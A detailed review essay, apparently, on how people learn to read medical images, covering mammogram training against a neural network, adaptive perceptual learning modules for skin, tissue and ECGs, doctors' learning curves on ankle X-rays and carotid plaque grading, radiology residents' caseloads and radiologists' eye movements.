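The same researchers ran the test mammograms through a 2019 neural network for detecting breast cancer. It did well on obvious and subtle cancers, but on the mammograms without a visible lesion its AUC was 0.505, about chance. A version that also used heat maps from a second network, which examines small patches for signs of malignancy, did better but still performed poorly. The researchers concluded that people can learn to detect complex signals that current networks don't easily capture.

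That goes too far, because the comparison was unequal. The network's task was to find cancers that are already visible, whereas the novices had seen almost two thousand lesion-free mammograms from women with cancer, labelled "abnormal". A network trained with those labels might well have found the signal, and might have used it better than radiologists do. The result does show that a network can detect cancer well without having learned everything in the image that is related to it.

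After training, the learners' average ratings agreed somewhat more with the network's scores than before. The correlation was 0.21 for the basic network and 0.32 for the version with heat maps. These correlations cover all 200 mammograms, and agreement about the 60 with visible lesions would be enough to produce them. People and the network may have been using some of the same texture, but the correlations don't establish this.

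### Why labels teach so little here

Suppose a novice already used the lesion-free signal as well as a radiologist does, with a d′ of 0.59. On a set that was half normal and half abnormal, they would be right 62% of the time. On the other 38% of trials, they would be marked wrong even though they had applied the best available rule. Feedback is even noisier for someone still looking for the rule. Each trial slightly shifts the weight the learner gives to different features, and nearly as many shifts go in the wrong direction as in the right one. Progress therefore has to be slow, however perceptive the learner is. By contrast, Hegdé's novices had evidence strong enough to support a d′ of 2.5, at which a good rule is right about 90% of the time.

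The York training may have made this worse by including visible cancers. Novices get more answers right by looking for lesions than by attending to the general texture, and each success reinforces that habit. Training only on lesion-free images would remove this incentive. A filter that brings out the texture would also remove it, if one of those Raat and Evans tested makes the difference clearer to novices too.

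The best evidence that people can learn a signal nobody can point to therefore comes from radiologists. In earlier work by Evans's group, non-experts performed at chance on the half-second task, so the ability probably comes from experience. Nobody set out to teach it, and the radiologists can't explain it. Their d′ of 0.59 on the opposite breast is the relevant lower bound on how well people can learn such a signal. They learned it over years of reading up to 4,000 mammograms each annually, usually with much more information than a label.

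### Guesses that are better than guesses

When the evidence is stronger, novices can learn to make quick judgements that they can't explain. DiGirolamo and colleagues trained 20 undergraduates to sort microscope images of skin tissue into normal and four kinds of disease. The training took 45 minutes on average, and feedback highlighted the diseased area. The students then saw 288 images for half a second each, decided whether each was normal, and said whether they had known the answer or guessed.

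Their d′ was 1.06 overall and 1.03 on images they had not seen before. On the 45% of answers they called guesses, it was still 0.68. When they correctly called an image abnormal, they named the right disease 35% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers conclude that two processes are involved, one conscious and one unconscious.

The students' guesses don't prove that. People may say they are guessing when they have weak evidence, which in signal detection theory still yields answers that are better than chance. The students also took no half-second test before training, so it is unclear how much of the d′ of 1.06 was due to the training. These images also contained visible disease. The students had learned to find it with its location marked, and to recognise it fast, whereas radiologists looking at the opposite breast are recognising something that has no location to mark.

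Learning what normal tissue looks like may nevertheless help people detect such a signal. When students said they knew the answer, those who had needed fewer practice images to master normal tissue did better, and this accounted for 44% of the variation between them. The number of diseased images they had needed made no difference, so general learning speed doesn't explain the result. DiGirolamo and colleagues suggest that people detect abnormality by comparing an image with a mental template of a normal one. With 20 students and six possible predictors, the correlation could be due to chance, but the distortion group at Brown, whose false alarms fell by two thirds, also seems to have learned a good deal about normal tissue. If the idea is right, trainers could begin with many normal images, without needing to know what the abnormal signal is or where it appears.

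## Adaptive training modules for skin, tissue and heart traces

In *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, the students who learned to sort skin tissue practised on an online course that the psychologist Philip Kellman, the physiologist Sally Krasne and their colleagues had built for medical students in Los Angeles. It is one of a series called perceptual and adaptive learning modules, which also cover skin lesions, heart traces and heart ultrasounds. Most training studies show everybody the same number of images, but in these modules learners continue until they meet a set standard, and their answers determine what they see next. People have improved a great deal in less than two hours on the modules, but it is unclear how much the adaptive part contributes, or whether ordinary study for the same time would have worked as well.

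### Short trials and a standard to reach

*Accelerating expertise* (Kellman and Krasne, 2018) describes a module for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity as a set of 12 traces. The module teaches 15 diagnoses. Twelve are conditions that change the shape of the traces, such as a recent heart attack, and three concern the heart's rate. Each diagnosis typically has 30–40 ECGs, all from different patients, so learners seldom see the same ECG twice.

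On each trial, the learner has 30 seconds to choose between four diagnoses. The module then gives the correct answer, describes the key features of that diagnosis and marks them on the traces. After a correct answer, it also shows how long the learner took. Once the learner has recognised a diagnosis three times in a row, each time within 15 seconds, the module drops it. Training ends when no diagnoses are left.

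The modules have a time limit because a slow correct answer may come from working through memorised rules, whereas a fast one suggests that the learner recognised the pattern. Kellman and Krasne call an answer "fluent" if it is both correct and fast enough. The limit is 12 seconds for tissue slides and 6 seconds for skin lesions.

### Choosing the next image

Mettler, Massey and Kellman (2011), in *Improving Adaptive Learning Technology through the Use of Response Times*, give the rule that decides what comes next. After every trial, the software calculates a priority score for each category, and the category with the highest score supplies the next image. The score for category i is

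Pᵢ = a(Nᵢ − D)[b(1 − αᵢ) log(RTᵢ/r) + αᵢW]

where

- Nᵢ is the number of trials since the category last appeared
- D is an enforced delay, usually 2 trials
- αᵢ is 0 if the learner's last answer for the category was right and 1 if it was wrong
- RTᵢ is the time the learner took over that answer
- W is the weight given to an error
- a, b and r are constants that the designers set to suit the material.

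Because αᵢ is either 0 or 1, only one of the two terms in the square brackets applies at a time. After a wrong answer, it is W, which is large. After a right answer, it is the response-time term, which increases with the time the learner took. Mettler and colleagues use the logarithm because the difference between 2 and 12 seconds probably matters more than the difference between 20 and 30.

The factor (Nᵢ − D) raises a category's priority with every trial. It also keeps the category from returning while the answer is still fresh in the learner's mind. With a D of 2, the score is negative on the next trial and zero on the one after, so at least two other images normally come in between. The ECG module requires three, which corresponds to a D of 3.

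Suppose that a learner is practising three skin diseases, with D = 2, W = 20, a = b = 1, r = 1 second and natural logarithms. (These values are only for illustration.)

| Disease | Last answer | Trials since then | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis | Wrong | 3 | (3 − 2) × 20 = 20 |
| Ringworm | Right, in 10 seconds | 8 | (8 − 2) × 2.30 = 13.8 |
| Vitiligo | Right, in 2 seconds | 12 | (12 − 2) × 0.69 = 6.9 |

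The learner therefore sees a new picture of psoriasis. If they get it right in 4 seconds, the score for psoriasis drops to (1 − 2) × 1.39, or −1.4, on the following trial. The other two have meanwhile risen to 16.1 and 7.6, so ringworm comes next. A category with a wrong answer reaches a score of 20 after 3 trials, one with a right answer in 10 seconds after 11, and one with a right answer in 2 seconds after 31. (The designers have to set r below the fastest realistic answer. If an answer took less time than r, the logarithm would be negative, and the category would become less urgent the longer it waited.)

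The rule is based on research into memory for facts, which suggests that recalling something strengthens the memory more when the recall takes effort. If so, the best time to show an item again is after the longest interval at which the learner will still get it right. A fast answer is a sign that the interval can be longer, so the formula lengthens it.

Mettler and colleagues tested the system on 50 students learning the positions of 24 African countries on a map. Half used it, and the other half used a well-known 1972 system by the psychologist Richard Atkinson, which estimates how well the learner knows each item and picks the one that another trial is most likely to fix in memory permanently. The students on the new system scored 83% on a test immediately afterwards, against 73% for the others, and gained 53% more per trial. A week later, the advantage per trial was still 48% among the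 41 students who came back.

The gain per trial overstates the new system's advantage, because its users stopped once they had met the standard, while the others continued for 234 trials or 45 minutes. Trials spent on countries a student already knows lower the gain per trial, whatever order they come in. The higher test score is better evidence. But a country looks the same on the map every time, so the students were memorising facts, whereas the medical modules teach people to recognise new examples. Kellman and Krasne cite Mettler and Kellman's *Adaptive response-time-based category sequencing in perceptual learning* (2014) as evidence that the system also works better than a random order for perceptual categories. The studies with medical students did not test this, because they evaluated whole modules and can't separate the effect of the sequencing from that of the images, the feedback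 or the retirement of categories.

### Trials in Los Angeles

The figures for tissue slides and skin lesions in the table come from Kellman, and those for ECGs from Kellman and Krasne. Students took one test just before the module and another just after it. Neither test gave feedback or used images from the module.

| Module and learners | Correct before → after | Speed before → after |
|---|---|---|
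| Tissue slides, 161 first-year students | 54% → 66% | 15.8 → 6.2 seconds |
| Tissue slides, 162 second-year students | 51% → 64% | 8.9 → 5.3 seconds |
| Skin lesions, 79 first-year volunteers | 66% → 84% | 8.4 → 3.9 seconds |
| Skin lesions, 161 second-year students | 82% → 88% | 9.0 → 3.7 seconds |
| ECGs, third-year students | 54% → 86% | 30% → 66% fluent |
| ECGs, fourth-year students | 58% → 85% | 33% → 68% fluent |
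| ECGs, emergency medicine residents | 76% → 90% | 46% → 78% fluent |

The tissue and skin modules typically took 15–35 minutes. The ECG module took third-year students an hour and a half on average and residents 40 minutes. After the module, the students read the ECGs more accurately than residents who had not yet used it, although the residents had several more years of training. Like the finding that hip-fracture novices matched radiologists, this result applies to one narrow test, and the students had just practised in its format.

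Some of the gain on ECGs may have come from students answering faster, without getting any better at telling the diagnoses apart. The test counted an answer as correct only if it came within 30 seconds, so a student who worked through the trace step by step, as textbooks teach, could have known how to reach the diagnosis but run out of time.

*Applying perceptual and adaptive learning techniques for teaching introductory histopathology* (Krasne, Hillman and colleagues, 2013) describes the tissue module in full. The module used 261 images of injured, inflamed, cancerous and normal skin at low and high magnification. Students took a further test on new cases six to seven weeks later. The first-years had become less accurate by then, while the second-years showed no significant decline. Krasne and colleagues conclude that retention was good, because a score combining accuracy and speed was still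 far above its starting level in both year groups. But that score had initially risen much more than accuracy, so it could stay high even if students lost a good part of their gain in accuracy. According to Insight Learning Technology's *Histopathology PALM Training*, the later test was also optional, and the students who took it may have been the keener ones.

*Training pattern recognition of skin lesion morphology, configuration, and distribution* (Rimoin, Altieri and colleagues, 2015) tested three modules on describing skin lesions. One taught the form of a single lesion, such as a blister or an ulcer, another the pattern that several lesions make together, and the third their distribution over the body. Gains ranged from 1.1 to 2.2 standard deviations. This effect size, which is unrelated to d′, measures improvement relative to the spread of students' scores, so it can be large even when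 the improvement is small. The second-years in the table improved by only six percentage points on skin lesions, but their scores were so close together that this was a gain of 0.76 standard deviations.

Students seem to remember skin lesions better than tissue slides. Insight Learning Technology's *Dermatology PALM Training* reports that the 79 first-year volunteers retook the test a year later, before using the module a second time. They scored higher than they had at the start and higher than classmates who had not volunteered. Both groups had been taught about skin disease in the meantime, so the comparison with classmates is much stronger evidence about the module than the volunteers' improvement. However, students who volunteer for extra training may be more interested in the subject, and would probably have scored somewhat higher anyway.

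A year later, 113 students who had used the ECG module in their third year got 67% right, compared with 58% for 143 students who had not used it. The shares of fluent answers were 50% and 33%. Kellman and Krasne describe the remaining advantage as a substantial part of the improvement. Just after training, third-years had scored 28 points higher than fourth-years who had not used the module, so roughly a third of the advantage in accuracy and about half of the advantage in fluency remained after a year. This is still a fair result for 90 minutes of practice. Novices at Brown University who had learned to find calcifications in mammograms kept more of their improvement after six months, but they had to remember only one kind of lesion, while the ECG students had to remember 15 diagnoses.

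Kellman and Krasne also mention a module on ultrasound images of the heart, which Romito and colleagues tested on trainee anaesthetists in 2016. According to an editorial in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*, such modules could revolutionise anaesthetists' training.

### Trials elsewhere

The Botswana modules addressed a shortage of teaching pictures of dark skin. Redness can be subtle on dark skin, or look brown or purple, so a doctor who has learned from pictures of light skin may miss an infection. Slaught, Madu and colleagues (2021), in *Novel Education Modules Addressing the Underrepresentation of Skin of Color*, cite a review of six common dermatology textbooks in which only 10.3% of the images showed dark skin. They rebuilt the three Los Angeles modules with pictures of dark skin and added a fourth on the 15 skin conditions most often diagnosed at the main referral clinic in Botswana.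 The four modules had 49 categories in total, with about 33 images each.

Between 45 and 49 of the 53 fourth-year students at the University of Botswana completed each module, usually at the start of a two-week placement in dermatology. The four modules together took just under two hours. Accuracy and fluency rose by 1.8 to 2.5 standard deviations. At the end of the academic year, typically 10 to 21 weeks later, accuracy on three of the modules was still significantly higher than before training, but accuracy on the module about distribution over the body was not. Fluency had faded faster than accuracy, the opposite of the result for ECGs in Los Angeles. Only 14 to 19 students took each of these later tests, and they had seen patients with skin disease in the meantime.

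Slaught and colleagues also tested fifth-year students who had done the same placement a year earlier without the modules. Before using the modules, these fifth-years were no more accurate than fourth-years who had not yet had the placement, although their answers were somewhat more fluent. On the later tests, the fourth-years were significantly more accurate than the fifth-years on every module except the one about the form of lesions, but they were not significantly more fluent. The modules therefore seem to have improved lasting accuracy more than the placement did. But with only six to eight fifth-years, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the placement on accuracy. It also did not compare training on dark skin with training on light skin, so it does not show how well a skill learned on one transfers to the other.

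Knapp, Slaught and colleagues (2022), in *Novel Diagnostic Educational Resource*, used a different platform to teach five patterns of inflammation in skin under the microscope. It shows every learner 200 training images and adapts only how long each image stays on the screen, from 1.5 to 10 seconds depending on the learner's accuracy. The 26 residents in the analysis scored 75.8% on a test before training and 92.9% on a test afterward. Fifteen others took the two tests with no training in between and went from 73.7% to 80.7%.

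The difference in improvement, 10.1 percentage points, was significant (p = 0.011). The paper prints its 95% confidence interval as −2.5 to 17.8, but the lower end must be about +2.5 to fit the p-value. Only 41 of the 93 people who began the course finished it, so the residents were not a random sample of those who tried it. Knapp and colleagues also did not assign people to the two groups at random, and they could not retest anyone later.

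The untrained residents gained seven points, so any trial with only a test before and a test after may overstate the effect of training. Everybody saw the same images in the same order, so the second test may have been easier, or people may have learned something from taking the first. With 15 people, the gain could also be chance, as its confidence interval just includes zero. But if a similar effect occurred in Los Angeles, it would account for about half of the 12- and 13-point gains on tissue slides.

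### Would other study have worked as well?

None of these trials compared a module with equal time spent learning the same images another way. Kellman reports one experiment in which adaptive modules beat conventional study, but the premedical students in it were learning facts, such as the symptoms of meningitis. The table does allow a rough comparison for the skin module. First-year volunteers scored 84% after about half an hour with the module, slightly more than the 82% that second-years scored after lectures and an online course but before their own session with it. Some of the second-years may also have used the module the year before, which would make the lectures look more effective than they were. However, the volunteers took the test minutes after practising, which may have raised their scores.

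Independent studies have not settled the matter. Salava and Salmela (2022), in *Perceptual learning modules in undergraduate dermatology teaching*, gave 39 Finnish students a set of skin pictures before, during and at the end of a dermatology course. The students became more accurate, faster and more confident, but the course itself may explain some of the improvement. In a German study from 2026, *Testing undergraduate medical students’ ability to correctly identify skin conditions*, students took a seminar on disease in dark skin that borrowed some methods from perceptual training but was not an adaptive module. They improved on all eight conditions, including melasma, a common condition that causes dark patches, which only 26.8% had recognised beforehand. Other kinds of teaching can therefore also produce large gains on a picture test taken just afterwards.

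Most of the evidence for the modules also comes from people with a stake in them. Rimoin and colleagues disclose that Kellman, a co-author of most of the trials, is president of Insight Learning Technology, which offers the modules and holds patents on the methods. Slaught and colleagues thank the company for its support, but their paper declares no conflicts of interest. The results may still be right, and the gains on ECGs are too large to be explained by wishful analysis. But these ties are a reason to want an independent randomised comparison, with a test some weeks after training.

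A more basic limitation for machine-discovered visual concepts is that the modules teach categories that already have names and descriptions. The feedback in the ECG module describes the features to look for. Students had usually met the categories in lectures, and most groups got more than half of the answers right before they began the training. Much of what they gained was what Kellman calls fluency, and their response times support this.

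The skin modules in Botswana gave no such descriptions, only a green highlight on the correct answer. But many of their labels, such as "linear" and "grouped", are ordinary words that describe what to look for in a rash. The label for a new distinction found by a network would not give students that hint, so the modules don't show that labels alone would be enough to teach it.

### What a count of trials adds

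A fixed course gives only a final score for each learner, while a course that continues to a standard also shows how many trials each learner needed and how many people reached the standard at all. This matters because very different results can produce the same average. The appendicitis students had an average d′ of 0.97 at the end of their course. If all of them had been near that level, people could learn the task moderately well. If half had been near 2 and half near 0, some people could learn it quite well, and a trainer would want to find out what they were doing differently.

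Hegdé's novices and the trainee surgeons who practised on children's X-rays both took courses of this kind. DiGirolamo and colleagues based their finding about normal tissue on counts from the tissue module. Although the software records every trial, Kellman and Krasne and Slaught and colleagues report only how many minutes their learners took.

A count means little if the standard is too easy. In Los Angeles, the first-year students had met the standard for every category of tissue, but minutes later they got only 66% of new slides right. The test slides may have been harder, but a run of three correct answers is also simply a weak requirement. If a learner answers correctly with probability p each time, the average number of trials before the first run of three is

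1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³

A learner who gets a third of the slides wrong (p = 0.66) will retire the category after about seven trials on average, provided that the answers are fast enough. Someone guessing among four answers would need 84 trials on average.

When a task has two possible answers, such as telling men's retinas from women's, someone guessing would get three in a row right after 14 trials on average. Requiring ten in a row would raise that to 2,046 trials, compared with 67 for someone who is right 75% of the time. But a long run is a poor standard for a faint signal. Even a learner who used the lesion-free signal in mammograms as well as radiologists do would be right only about 62% of the time and would need around 300 trials to get ten in a row by luck. Accuracy over blocks of trials, which Hegdé used, is a better measure, as long as the blocks are large enough for the level of accuracy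 being measured.

The rest of the adaptive system does not suit a two-way distinction either. With a D of 2 and only two categories, the category just shown always has a negative score, so the other would always come next and the learner could answer without looking. A trainer would have to keep showing both categories, choose between them at random, and apply the standard to both together. Adaptive sequencing could still be useful within each category if the trainer could sort the images into kinds, for example by bringing back the kinds a learner tends to get wrong.

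When people practise until they reach a standard, researchers may also be tempted to count only those who reach it. Slaught and colleagues analysed only students who completed all the assessments, and more than half of those who started Knapp's course dropped out, some after technical problems. If slow learners are more likely to give up, the average number of trials among those who finish will be too low for people in general. Some people may never reach the standard for a distinction that nobody has learned before. The trainer should therefore fix a maximum number of trials in advance and report how many people reached that maximum without meeting the standard.

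## Learning curves of doctors over hundreds and thousands of cases

An hour-long training module shows how quickly people start to learn a visual skill, but not how much they could eventually learn. Doctors read images for years, and their learning curves usually flatten, often within a few hundred cases. But there is little good evidence that the flat part is the most people can learn. The teaching, the test or the images could have held the doctors back, and some of them were probably still improving.

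### Ankle X-rays

Martin Pusic and Kathy Boutis, who work in pediatric emergency medicine, have tracked doctors as they go through 234 ankle X-ray cases, all of children checked for a possible fracture. For each case, the doctor reads a brief history, looks at three views of the ankle, answers "normal" or "abnormal", and clicks on any fracture. A fracture counts as found only if the click is in the right place. The software then highlights the fracture and shows the radiologist's report.

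Pusic, Boutis and colleagues (2016), in *A primer on the statistical modelling of learning curves*, analysed the results of 20 medical students and 18 doctors in training. They split each person's cases into 13 sets of 18 and fitted straight lines to the scores. The fitted scores rose from about 60% correct in the first set to 71% in the last for the students, and from 63% to 81% for the doctors.

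A straight line hides changes in the rate of learning. When the researchers first analysed the 18 doctors, they found only noise for about 20 cases, then the fastest improvement up to case 50, then slower improvement that was still going on at case 234. The hit rate they reported, a running average over all cases so far, was 50% at case 20, 54% at case 50 and 60% at case 234. Undoing the averaging gives a hit rate of roughly 50% on the first 20 cases, 57% on the next 30 and 62% on the remaining 184. The fastest learning must therefore have come within the first hour or two, but the doctors still missed more than a third of the fractures in the last 184 cases.

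It is hard to say exactly where such curves bend. In *Prostate MRI learning curves*, trainees read 200 prostate scans, and their reading times fell most over the first 50. The researchers estimated that the bend for radiology trainees came at 39 cases, with a confidence interval of 5 to 83. Speed is also a poor guide to accuracy, because the doctors reading ankle images kept getting faster after their accuracy had more or less levelled off.

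Pusic and colleagues also fitted curves that level off at an asymptote, which they estimated at 72% for the students and 84% for the doctors, each with a standard error of about 3 points. But the standard error of the students' learning rate was larger than the rate itself, so the data hardly constrain how their curve bends. The students' asymptote looks precise only because the formula assumes that the curve levels off.

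Even if both asymptotes are right, they are not limits on what people can learn. The doctors were once medical students, and more training presumably raised their asymptote. Pusic and colleagues call the asymptote a property of the learning system, meaning the most that learners would gain from these cases with this feedback. Starvaggi and colleagues report that, ten years later, trainee surgeons using similar software with a larger collection of X-rays reached 90% on ankles and feet in 24 of 35 attempts. The doctors, cases and scoring were different, but the result is a reason not to treat 84% as a ceiling.

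Experienced doctors seem to have had little left to learn from the original 234 cases. Boutis, Pecaric and Seeto (2010), in *Using Signal Detection Theory to Model Changes in Serial Learning*, added five senior emergency doctors and three radiologists to the 38 learners. The learners' d′ rose steadily, while the senior doctors' started higher and stayed level. With only eight experienced doctors, the study could easily have missed a small improvement. The learners also tended to answer "normal", and this bias was weaker in people with more training, so experienced readers may find some of the extra fractures because they are more willing to report one.

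### How much learners differ

The average learning curve matches hardly any individual doctor's curve. In *Learning Curve Basis of CBME*, Pusic and Boutis (2022) plot the 18 doctors' curves together, and the lines start at very different heights, cross, and jump at different points. They use the plot to argue for competency-based medical education (CBME), in which trainees practise until they reach a standard instead of for a fixed time.

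Some of this variation is due to chance. A score on 18 cases is so noisy that a person who learned nothing could easily appear to gain or lose 10 percentage points over the course. Six of the 38 learners had lines that sloped downwards, including one student whose score fell by about 18 points. But even if everybody had improved at the average rate for their group, about three would have appeared to get worse. The learners probably did differ in how fast they learned, though by less than it appears from the plot.

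Pusic and Boutis also point out that the gap between the best and worst performers narrows considerably with practice, and take this as a sign that training makes a group more reliable. However, their plot shows running averages, which would converge even if the doctors still differed as much as they had at the start, because chance alone gives a running average a standard error of about 15 points after 10 cases and 3 points after 234. The straight lines fitted to each doctor's separate sets provide a fairer test. The standard deviation between doctors on those lines fell from about 11 points to 8, a much smaller change that could itself be due to chance.

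The number of cases that people need to reach a standard varies much more. The surgeons in Starvaggi and colleagues' study needed a median of 141 cases to reach 90% in one region of the body, but successful attempts took anywhere from 58 to 909. The lower figure reflects the software, which did not report a score until the learner had done at least 25 cases with a fracture and 25 without. The upper figure is more useful for planning a course. In *Optimizing Radiology Resident Competency in Pediatric Musculoskeletal Radiograph Interpretation*, which used the same X-rays, a quarter of the radiology trainees who reached the standard needed more than 315 cases. A study that stopped at 200 cases would have counted many people as failures when they only needed more cases.

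Nobody can yet predict who will learn quickly. The surgeons' year of training did not significantly predict whether they would reach the standard. Waite and colleagues describe a study in which medical students who were better at finding figures hidden in a drawing were also better at finding lung nodules on X-rays. There was no such link among residents and qualified radiologists. This may mean that training soon outweighs natural ability, as the researchers concluded, or that people with little ability for the work had chosen another specialty.

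### Scoring plaque in the carotid artery

The carotid arteries run up the neck to the brain, and fatty plaque in their walls can cause a stroke. In 2024, radiologists introduced the Plaque-RADS system for grading this plaque. Grade 1 means no plaque, and grade 2 means plaque less than 3 mm thick. Grade 3 plaque is at least 3 mm thick or has an ulcer, and grade 4 plaque has a dangerous complication, such as internal bleeding. In *Inter-reader agreement in multimodality imaging of carotid plaque-RADS* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), nine readers graded 250 patients. Three read ultrasound, three CT and three MRI. Each group had a beginner with less than six months' experience, an intermediate reader and an expert with at least ten years'.

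The beginners and intermediate readers first went through 30 example cases with the experts. They then graded the patients in five sets of 50, and after each set they discussed their answers with a trainer. The researchers compared every reader's grades with those that two MRI experts had agreed on, and measured the agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

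Chance agreement is how often two readers would agree if each assigned grades at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. If two readers each call half of all plaques dangerous, they would agree on 50% by chance, so agreeing on 75% gives a kappa of 0.5. If each calls only a tenth dangerous, chance agreement is 82%, and they must agree on 91% to get the same kappa. For the four grades, Zhang and colleagues used a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

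| Reader | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, beginner | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Ultrasound, intermediate | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Ultrasound, expert | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| CT, beginner | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| CT, intermediate | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| CT, expert | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
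| MRI, beginner | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| MRI, intermediate | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

(Kappa with the two MRI experts. The MRI expert among the nine readers was one of the two, so has no row.)

The researchers conclude that most readers levelled off after 100 to 150 patients, and that the ultrasound beginner needed about 200. The study had only one reader of each kind, so these numbers may not hold for other readers. The plateaus are also uncertain, because the margin of error on most of the scores is close to 0.1, far larger than the changes between the last few sets. All eight readers' scores rose at every step, sometimes by less than 0.01. Scores from separate sets of patients should have fallen a few times by chance, so each reader's five scores may not be independent.

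Most puzzlingly, the ultrasound and CT experts also improved. They had a decade or more of experience and helped to run the training, yet their kappas rose by 0.14 and 0.13. The ultrasound beginner gained 0.22, and the CT beginner only 0.16. The later patients may have been easier to grade, or the experts may have been getting used to a system that was new to them too. Either explanation would also account for much of the beginners' improvement, so less of it could be attributed to learning to see.

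Agreement with the two MRI experts doesn't establish accuracy, because nobody examined the plaques themselves. A reader who made the same mistakes as the experts would score higher for making them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the MRI readers, who were looking at the same kind of image as the experts. Kappa also depends on both what readers can see and where they set the cutoffs between grades. A beginner who overestimates the thickness of every artery wall by half a millimetre will put many grade 2 plaques in grade 3. Correcting that habit raises kappa, even though the beginner hasn't learned to see anything new.

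When the researchers compared the beginner's ultrasound readings with an expert's instead of with MRI, the beginner levelled off at 0.75 rather than 0.50. Much of the apparent limit therefore came from the images. Ultrasound does not reliably show bleeding inside a plaque, so practice at reading it in the usual way would never bring full agreement with MRI. This is a better argument for a limit than a flat learning curve, but it applies only to the signs that people now look for. A network might find traces of the bleeding that experts have overlooked in ultrasound images.

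### Residents and thousands of cases

Doctors training as radiologists read far more images than anyone in these experiments. *Resident Case Volume Correlates with Clinical Performance Finding the Sweet Spot* (2018) covers 37 residents who graduated from one programme in Pittsburgh between 2015 and 2017. They read an average of 12,709 examinations each, with totals from 8,898 to 19,818. The main measure of performance was how often a senior radiologist changed a resident's preliminary report in a way that could immediately affect the patient's care. This happened with 1.1% of reports on average, and individual residents' rates ranged from 0.34% to 2.54%.

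Residents who had read more examinations did better, up to about 16,000, but those who had read more than that did worse. Their scores on the national board examination followed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that there is a "sweet spot" at which residents see plenty of cases without being overburdened.

The evidence for the rise is more convincing than the evidence for the fall. If the residents' totals roughly followed a bell curve, only about three of the 37 read more than 16,000 examinations. The researchers also fitted a polynomial, and the simplest polynomial that can bend is a quadratic, which has to turn downwards after it flattens, even if the busiest residents merely stopped improving. Case logs from all accredited radiology residencies in the United States show a similar pattern for one year's residents, whose chances of passing their board exam peaked at about 11,000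 examinations read in the first three years. This makes it less likely that the Pittsburgh result was a fluke, but the analysis again used a quadratic.

Neither result is a learning curve like the ankle study's, which tracked each person's improvement on the same cases. The Pittsburgh figures compare different people at the end of their training, and nobody assigned their caseloads at random. Capable residents may get through more cases because the work comes easily to them, while hasty residents may get through more but make more mistakes. Residents on the busiest rotations may have had less time to read each scan and to study for the examination. Any of these would produce a link between caseload and performance even if the residents had learned nothing from the extra cases.

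The same difficulty affects the finding that radiologists who read more mammograms in a year do better at the half-second task, because those who are good at mammography may choose to do more of it.

A total of 12,709 examinations is also spread across many skills. United States rules require residents to read at least 1,900 chest X-rays, but only 300 mammograms and 60 MRI scans of the spine. A novice in a perceptual training study may therefore see more examples of one narrow distinction in an afternoon than a resident sees in years.

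### Where experts look

Experience changes how radiologists search an image as well as how accurately they read it. Experts usually look at an abnormality sooner than novices do, and they look at fewer places first. Novices spend longer on conspicuous but irrelevant structures, such as the heart when searching the lungs. The experts' search skills are specific to their work. In studies that Waite and colleagues review, radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in the children's picture books, and senior radiologists were no better than junior ones at finding hospitals on a map.

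A trainee whose eyes move like an expert's can still be much less accurate, because readers can miss lesions they have looked at. Researchers divide missed lesions into three kinds according to how long the reader looked at them. In a search error, the reader's eyes never land on the lesion. In a recognition error, they land on it too briefly to take in its features. Taking them in requires between half a second and a second, depending on the type of image. In a decision error, the reader looks for long enough but dismisses the lesion anyway. Better eye movements can prevent search errors but not decision errors.

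Teaching eye movements directly has had mixed results. Students who learned to inspect chest X-rays in a fixed order covered more of the image than untrained students but interpreted it no better. Physician assistants who learned specific eye movements for chest X-rays got better at finding nodules. The fixed order may have failed because experts don't use one. Waite, Farooq and colleagues (2019), in *A Review of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, describe experts' search as free and guided by whatever the X-ray shows. They add that experts cannot report accurately where they look, so the search patterns experts recommend to students may not be the ones they use.

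If a machine discovered a visual concept, learners would have no expert whose eye movements they could copy. Eye tracking could still help a trainer work out why learners were stuck, if the trainer knew which part of the image the network relied on. If learners never looked at that part, an arrow pointing to it might be enough, as it seems to have been for the students in the appendicitis study. If they looked and still chose wrongly, they might need more examples, or they might be unable to see the difference.

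### Late feedback and easy tests

Unlike learners in perceptual training, radiologists at work often find out months later, or never, whether they were right. A missed cancer may be discovered only when the patient falls ill and goes to another hospital. Starvaggi and colleagues note that surgical training, too, often lacks structured feedback. Without it, readers have only their own judgement to learn from, and they mistake their confident errors for successes. The trainee surgeons were wrong in 7.8% of the answers they had marked as definite, mostly because they missed injuries. The software corrected them each time, but in a clinic many of these errors would have gone unnoticed.

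Positive cases are also rare in screening. If five women in every thousand have breast cancer, a radiologist who reads 4,000 mammograms a year will see about 20 cancers, and miss some of them. The novices who trained at York for nine hours saw visible cancers 1,944 times, which would take that radiologist almost a century. A radiologist's curve may therefore flatten after some years because informative cases arrive so slowly, and more of them might start it rising again. (The York novices learned little from all those cancers, but they never found out where the lesions were.)

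Learning can also appear to plateau because a test is too easy. In one study that Waite and colleagues describe, senior doctors and advanced residents were better than junior residents at detecting faint lesions on CT, but the groups did about equally well on high-contrast lesions. A researcher who had tested only high-contrast lesions would have concluded that nobody improves after the first years of residency. The hip-fracture test, on which radiologists and residents barely differed, may also have been too easy.

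In 1949, the radiologist Henry Garland found that his colleagues missed or misread about a third of abnormal X-rays. Waite and colleagues report that the rate is still about the same, and they blame the way hospitals select and train radiologists. But researchers generally define an error as a disagreement with a panel of experts, and measured rates have ranged from 13% to 90% depending on the definition and the cases. Scans have also become more numerous and complex, so radiologists could have improved a good deal even if their error rate hasn't changed.

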